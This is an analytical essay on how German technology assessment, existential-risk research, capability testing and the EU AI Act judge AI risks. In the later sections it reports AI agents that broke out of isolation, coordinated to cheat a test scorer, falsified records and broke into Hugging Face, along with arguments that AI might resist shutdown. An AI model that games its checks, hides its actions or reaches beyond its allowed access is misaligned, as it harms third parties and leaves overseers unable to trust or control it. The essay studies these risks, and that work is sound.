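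This explains the failure Albrecht treats as most important. The system produces plausible language with no built-in link between a statement and a source, so it can invent facts and references and present them as confidently as correct ones. Specialists call this hallucination. One critic Albrecht cites rejects the word because it makes a consequence of the design sound like an illness.

Albrecht also writes that models can repeat prejudices in their training data, that even experts cannot fully explain a given answer, and that long conversations can drift because each reply builds on the earlier ones. Microsoft limited conversation length after its Bing chatbot insulted a journalist and declared its love for him. Researchers disagreed about whether larger models understood tasks in some sense or only recombined patterns of words, and Albrecht reports both views without choosing between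 them.

### Schools, jobs, science and public debate

Albrecht covered education in the most detail. ChatGPT could explain material in simpler words, set practice questions and help teachers prepare lessons for different levels, but it could also write students' homework for them. Software could not reliably detect AI-written text, and a ban would be hard to enforce. Albrecht therefore discussed changes to assessment, such as oral examinations or asking students to document how they had worked.

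Albrecht thought that students who rely on ChatGPT too much might not learn to write or judge information, but that good teaching and students' own motivation would limit this. Early observations suggested that stronger pupils benefited more, although ChatGPT could also help children who get little support at home. The evidence was thin. Much of it came from pupils quoted in the press, whose accounts Albrecht called anecdotal, and from teachers who had chosen to join the debate.

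The paper forecasts that language models will change work more than they will replace workers en masse. Unlike earlier automation, they could affect highly qualified people such as programmers, lawyers and journalists. But journalists also research and check facts, and programmers do more than write code. Albrecht pointed to IBM's Watson, an earlier AI system that had fallen short of many expectations, and thought greater competition and stress were more likely problems than job losses. These inferences were reasonable in 2023, but they rested on older technology and early opinion because hardly anyone had yet measured how the new models affected employment.

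In science, the models could take over routine writing and help researchers who are less fluent in English. They could also flood journals with papers that nobody has time to check. Answers without sources are a particular problem in research, because readers need to know where an idea came from. The journals *Nature* and *Science* had already refused to accept AI systems as authors, since only people can take responsibility for results.

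Albrecht's concern about public debate goes beyond deliberate disinformation, which language models make easier to produce. Readers could once judge many texts by their form, because careless sources often wrote carelessly. If every text is fluent, readers have to check the content, and trust may fall even when nobody intends to deceive them. Bavaria's public broadcaster tried using GPT-3 for short explanations of climate change and found it quicker to write them from scratch than to check the results. The research ministry used ChatGPT to answer a written question from a member of the Bundestag and disclosed this only afterwards.

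The study also usefully questions the problem a product claims to solve. Companies offer chatbots for people with mental illness as an answer to the shortage of therapists. Albrecht suggested asking first why more people were becoming ill, and whether digital technology was adding to their stress. His approach resembles that of the care-robot study, which began with the question of what good care means.

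### What the paper left out and what later models overtook

The speed of the work limited its scope. Albrecht offered questions for discussion and a few general ideas for policy, such as more transparency and labelling, instead of a full set of options for action. He left out primary schools and said little about vocational training. He also touched only briefly on the possibility that people might lose control of AI. One footnote mentions a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself across the internet and manipulate people to get past access checks. Another lists the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, along with criticism of it.

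Several statements about capabilities are now out of date. In the tests that Albrecht cites, ChatGPT made mistakes in arithmetic and simple logic. When asked whether ten kilograms of iron or of feathers weighed more, it answered iron. By October 2026 an OpenAI model was producing research papers in mathematics, about 45% of them with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026).

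ChatGPT could process only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, at a time. GPT-4 had raised this limit to as many as 32,768 tokens before the paper appeared. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so its answers could not reflect later events. Developers were beginning to remove this restriction by connecting chatbots to search engines.

According to Albrecht's paper, five companies had developed the 24 best-known generative models, and universities had built only two models without industry. Albrecht saw a risk that research and public institutions would come to depend on a few firms with the necessary data, computers and staff.

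### Deepfakes, agents and the longer projects

TAB has since returned to several of these subjects. In December 2025 it presented the committee with a study of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. Albrecht had expected models that handle pictures and sound as well as text to make deepfakes easier to produce.

TAB also published a horizon-scanning profile of "large action models", AI agents that carry out tasks in other software instead of only producing text. There was an early example in 2023, when an add-on let ChatGPT send emails as well as write them. Mistakes are harder to undo once an email has been sent, so the risk changes even if the error rate stays the same. TAB is similarly cautious in its own rules, which for now bar staff from using tools that act in their personal accounts.

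One larger project deals with AI in education, and another with AI, biotechnology and bioweapons. Neither was among the full projects TAB completed in 2024 and 2025. The education project was already under way when Albrecht wrote in April 2023, so schools had to respond to several generations of chatbots without its results.

### How quickly a study goes out of date

The weapons report took three years from commission to publication, and much of it is still usable. The ChatGPT paper took two months, yet parts of it were out of date almost immediately. This is mainly because legal principles and arguments about responsibility can remain valid through many new models, while a single new model may make a list of what a system cannot do outdated.

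Relying on published evidence makes this worse. OpenAI released GPT-4 ten days before Albrecht's closing date and did not disclose its size or the details of its training data. He had to rely largely on the company's own figures for the model's abilities. OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT to improve its mathematics, and Albrecht wrote that he could not check within the study whether the update had worked. Even a small set of test questions would have given a rough answer, although TAB would have had to repeat the test after the next update.

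Writing results as if/then chains helps with part of the problem. For example, if a weapon cannot recognise surrender, then using it against soldiers violates the principle of distinction. That reasoning stays valid when the technology improves, and a member of parliament can see which fact needs checking again. Someone still has to test whether the condition is true of a particular system, and TAB's studies do not include these tests.

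## Reviewing the arguments about uncontrollable AI, and how other approaches judge the risk

TAB's ChatGPT paper covered the loss of control over AI almost entirely in footnotes. ITAS took up the subject in 2024, with funding from the federal research ministry. According to ITAS's project page, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the researchers examined whether AI could escape human control and become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A sister project studied systemic risks, such as the effects of generative AI on society as a whole.

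Reinhard Heil's team planned to review the literature and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The team also planned interviews to relate the results to Germany. The project ended in 2025, and its publication list includes the literature review but no paper on the survey.

### What ITAS asked outside experts

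ITAS also sought an outside technical opinion for up to €70,000, with bids due in March 2025 and the finished work in September. ITAS's call for bids, *Existential risk of AI*, describes the disaster scenarios as speculative. The experts were to examine what conditions the scenarios would require and how far those conditions already hold, and to distinguish between verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture.

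ITAS asked which capabilities researchers consider dangerous, which of them current systems have, and how anyone could demonstrate them. It also asked whether testing capabilities one at a time is useful if the danger comes from a combination, and what else a system would need, such as access to resources or networks. In Grunwald's terms, these questions concern the "if" in an if/then chain.

Several questions dealt with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Suppose one AI system has to cut a company's energy bill and another has to design a bridge. Both would fail if someone switched them off or replaced their goal, and both might do better with more computing power. Each could therefore resist being switched off, protect its goal, improve itself and acquire resources, even though nobody had programmed it to.

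ITAS treated the thesis as open. It asked whether instrumental convergence is an assumption or follows from how advanced AI works, what evidence supports it, and whether existing systems can already develop such intermediate goals. To do so, besides having a goal, a system must plan several steps ahead and represent itself as part of the plan, and its training must have failed to make it accept correction.

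### Karl von Wendt's case for alarm

In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview in a technology assessment journal, Heil had already debated whether the danger is real with Karl von Wendt, who believes it is. Von Wendt wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels as Karl Olsberg. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can make decisions automatically and counter or get round everything people do to correct or stop those decisions.

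Von Wendt's argument comes more from economics and decision theory than from engineering. People who have a house built struggle to explain exactly what they want, the builder may prefer to do less work for the money, and defects may appear only years later. He expects all three problems to be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court. A goal may also omit something important. A system that needed ever more computing power might build enough server farms to overheat the planet. People could forbid that outcome, but they might not foresee others, just as nobody knew when industrialisation began that carbon dioxide would matter.

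Heil asked whether the technology of the time justified such thought experiments. Von Wendt conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini did not make and pursue long-term plans, but feared that the critical phase could begin before 2030. He wanted to stop developing general systems until people know how to control them, and to invest in specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He also called for research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for AI to become uncontrollable. ITAS asked outside experts for something similar a year later.

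The weakest step in his argument is the move from a badly specified goal to the destruction of humanity's future. Badly specified contracts are common, and most do limited damage. For his conclusion to hold, the system would have to be very capable and pursue its goal to an extreme, and he offers no experiment showing that it would. But he states his conditions clearly enough that evidence could support or contradict them.

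### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) published the project's literature review as *AI going rogue?*. Following hermeneutic TA, they studied what papers on existential risk assume and leave out. In their view, nobody can prove or disprove the scenarios in these papers, so they assessed how plausible the papers made them.

On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for English-language articles on AI and catastrophic risk, extinction or loss of control. They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates and checked the remaining 188 abstracts. They then read 110 papers and dropped 29 as unsuitable. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

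Many of the 81 remaining papers measure AI against humans. They cite the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, or victories at chess and Go, and so present progress as a contest that people may lose. Bareis and colleagues object that success in a closed game or a standard test does not prove general ability. Other papers define AI by functions such as planning, persuasion or hacking. The reviewers consider this an engineer's view of intelligence that ends up describing people as machines too.

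Many of the papers connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. According to one, AI will develop motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality. Such papers tend to switch from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define poorly, and to assume that a mind will emerge once algorithms perform well enough. Philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed that assumption for decades.

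Many papers also treat the future as something researchers can calculate. Several cite a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One paper estimates that AI agents based on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures create an impression of precision and pressure readers to act. In some papers the figures support longtermism, which the reviewers describe as valuing all possible future people above those alive today. However, the case for preventing a disaster this century doesn't depend on longtermism, because the disaster would kill people already alive.

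Some authors expect humans to lose control suddenly, with far more capable systems replacing AGI almost immediately. This would leave little time to act, and the papers do not make clear which warning signs to look for.

The reviewers were most struck that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. One exception is a paper by David Thorstad, who argues that rapid growth in capability would run into physical limits and scarce resources. Another author, Leggett, compares runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of returns on capital.

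Bareis and colleagues conclude that scenarios of uncontrollable AI are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. They would direct attention to how people use AI now and who owns the infrastructure. They also give readers a list of questions for judging papers on these scenarios, including whether an author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

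The review makes a good case that many published arguments are poor. But an unsupported premise can still be true, so the advice to policymakers goes further than the evidence. The choice of databases also limits the review. The reviewers acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. They also did not measure whether talk of extinction takes money or political effort away from present harms. They submitted the review in August 2025, a month before the technical opinion was due, so their original verdict did not rest on the opinion's findings.

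Other TA researchers have left the question more open. *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018, updated 2022), a two-page note by the Austrian Parliament's TA advisers, says the unanswered questions include what AI systems will be able to do and which goals they will follow. It adds that the systems may learn so quickly and in such complex ways that political control appears impossible.

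### Does a dangerous AI need a will?

Grunwald objects to the idea of AI taking over. In Grunwald and Frigo, he describes AI as sophisticated statistics that calculates but has no will or intentions, and therefore cannot dominate anyone. He thinks "dominance of AI" really means that people have stopped using their own judgement and handed their decisions to software. Like technology determinism, the phrase also hides the responsibility of the companies that develop AI for profit and decide what it is like.

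But an AI system could be dangerous without a will. A chess program does not want to win, but it blocks its opponent's plans because it selects moves that lead to victory. A system that selected actions in the world equally well could block attempts to switch it off for the same reason. Von Wendt's definition of uncontrollable AI fits this version of the argument, since it mentions only decisions and the ability to defeat corrections. This version does not depend on consciousness, so the reviewers' objections to talk of machine minds do not apply to it either.

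Grunwald can accept this reply and still keep his point about responsibility, because somebody trained the system, chose its task and connected it to other computers. His description of how AI works may be accurate, but it does not show that people will remain in control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published the fullest independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). To write it, two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned.

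OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The company meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They were trying to evade a check that OpenAI had never switched on, so a method of cheating they had found within hours would have worked.

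METR concluded that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. About 7% of the records also contained small falsifications from tests of ways to disguise an agent's actions. In the cases METR examined, the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

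This counts against Grunwald's claim that people simply hand control over. OpenAI gave the agents test tasks but did not delegate the decision to break into another company. The agents did that as a means to an end, and it was harmful whether or not they have a will. Bareis and colleagues could fairly object to METR's language, for example when it describes agents as excited, but the evidence of the attack does not depend on that wording.

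The case supports instrumental convergence only in part. The agents sought passwords, information and access to other computers because these would help with their tasks. But they were all taking the same kind of test, whereas the thesis is about agents with very different goals. They also did not consistently protect themselves. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from them, often because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent considered the activity malicious and refused to join, according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

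The agents were not uncontrollable in von Wendt's sense either, because Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. However, METR notes that OpenAI's systems remained compromised after that.

Grunwald's warning about hidden responsibility fits the case much better, because blaming rogue agents alone would leave out the human decisions involved. OpenAI ran the agents on shared software that did not separate its users. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that an OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet in May, seven weeks before the break-in. The agents also used a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone online, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its safeguards failed.

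METR could not say how far OpenAI was at fault, because its agreement with the company excluded the safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. Its investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records, and they warn that this AI was often unreliable. The main findings are clear enough, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### The EU AI Act's risk classes

The European Union's AI Act turns judgements about risk into legal duties. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the ITAS researchers Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), examines the value choices behind the Act and sets out its risk classes. The Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some that police use, must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Chatbots mainly have to meet transparency rules,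 and systems with minimal risk have no binding duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for models that pose systemic risks. Regulators judge whether a model poses such risks by its capabilities or by whether its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Grunwald commented on the draft in *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021), an interview with acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. He warned that a system in a low risk class can still cause harm, because people may use it in unforeseen ways, a worry he often raises, and because a system that learns can change in ways nobody predicted. The initial rating rests partly on assumptions, since no data from the future exist. Grunwald therefore wanted regular inspections, like the ones German cars undergo at the TÜV.

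The Hugging Face case strengthens his argument for continued checks, but also shows that they may need to start earlier than he suggested. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an inspection tied to a product launch would have come too late.

Orwat and colleagues are more concerned about who decides which risks are acceptable. Scientists can often measure the dose at which a chemical starts to cause harm, but no measurement can establish how much discrimination people should tolerate. The Act leaves many such choices to private standards bodies and to companies, most of which assess their own high-risk systems. Under certain criteria, a company may even decide that its system is not high-risk. Orwat and colleagues argue that these bodies lack democratic legitimacy, and they want public debate and legislation to settle the main value conflicts.

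Ebers's *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* defends risk-based regulation but criticizes the Act for applying it inconsistently. He thinks the Act contains the tools to correct this. Better risk classes would not resolve the objection from Orwat and colleagues, because someone would still have to decide how much risk each class allows.

### Four approaches compared

| | German TA | Research on existential risk and alignment | Capability tests | EU AI Act |
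|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Effects on society and assumptions in the debate | Whether advanced AI could escape control, and how to prevent it | What a particular model can do and how it behaves | Mainly the use of a system, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Who sets the question | Parliament for TAB; ITAS or its funders for other projects | Researchers and their funders | Developers, government institutes and outside testers | EU lawmakers and the European Commission |
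| What counts as evidence | Published research, expert opinions and the views of people affected | Theoretical arguments, forecasts and experiments | Test results and records of a model's actions and reasoning | Risk assessments, technical documents and compliance with standards |
| Who decides | Elected politicians | Developers and governments, if the research persuades them | Usually the developer, unless a government intervenes | Public authorities, with many decisions left to companies |

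German TA is the best of the four approaches for examining whether anyone should hand a task to AI at all, and who gains if they do. A capability test could show that a program sorts benefit claims accurately, but not whether claimants can still get a hearing from a person. However, TA researchers have to rely on others to find out what a new model does.

Research on existential risk starts from disasters that have never happened. This makes it speculative, as Bareis and colleagues complain, but it is useful because nobody could learn from a mistake that ended humanity. It gave ITAS the concept of instrumental convergence to investigate. It is weaker on the companies, supply chains and political choices that determine which systems people build.

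Capability testers can check some of these ideas on real models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. An AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, a year before cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face. But a test result applies only to one model under certain conditions, and METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

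Testers also depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, although it stands by its conclusions. Grunwald describes a similar tension in TA. METR now wants companies to record such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

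The AI Act is the only one of the four with legal force, and authorities can order companies to correct or withdraw a system. Its risk classes help least when the danger comes from an unexpected use or from a model still in the laboratory.

These approaches have more in common on biological weapons, the subject of one of TAB's current projects. Von Wendt does not expect a specialised system like AlphaFold to escape control, but he accepts that someone could misuse one to develop a weapon. That danger requires only a person with bad intentions and a system that follows instructions, so researchers can work on it without agreeing on whether AI could have goals of its own. Testers can measure how much help a model gives, and TA can compare ways of restricting access and how much each would hinder legitimate research.
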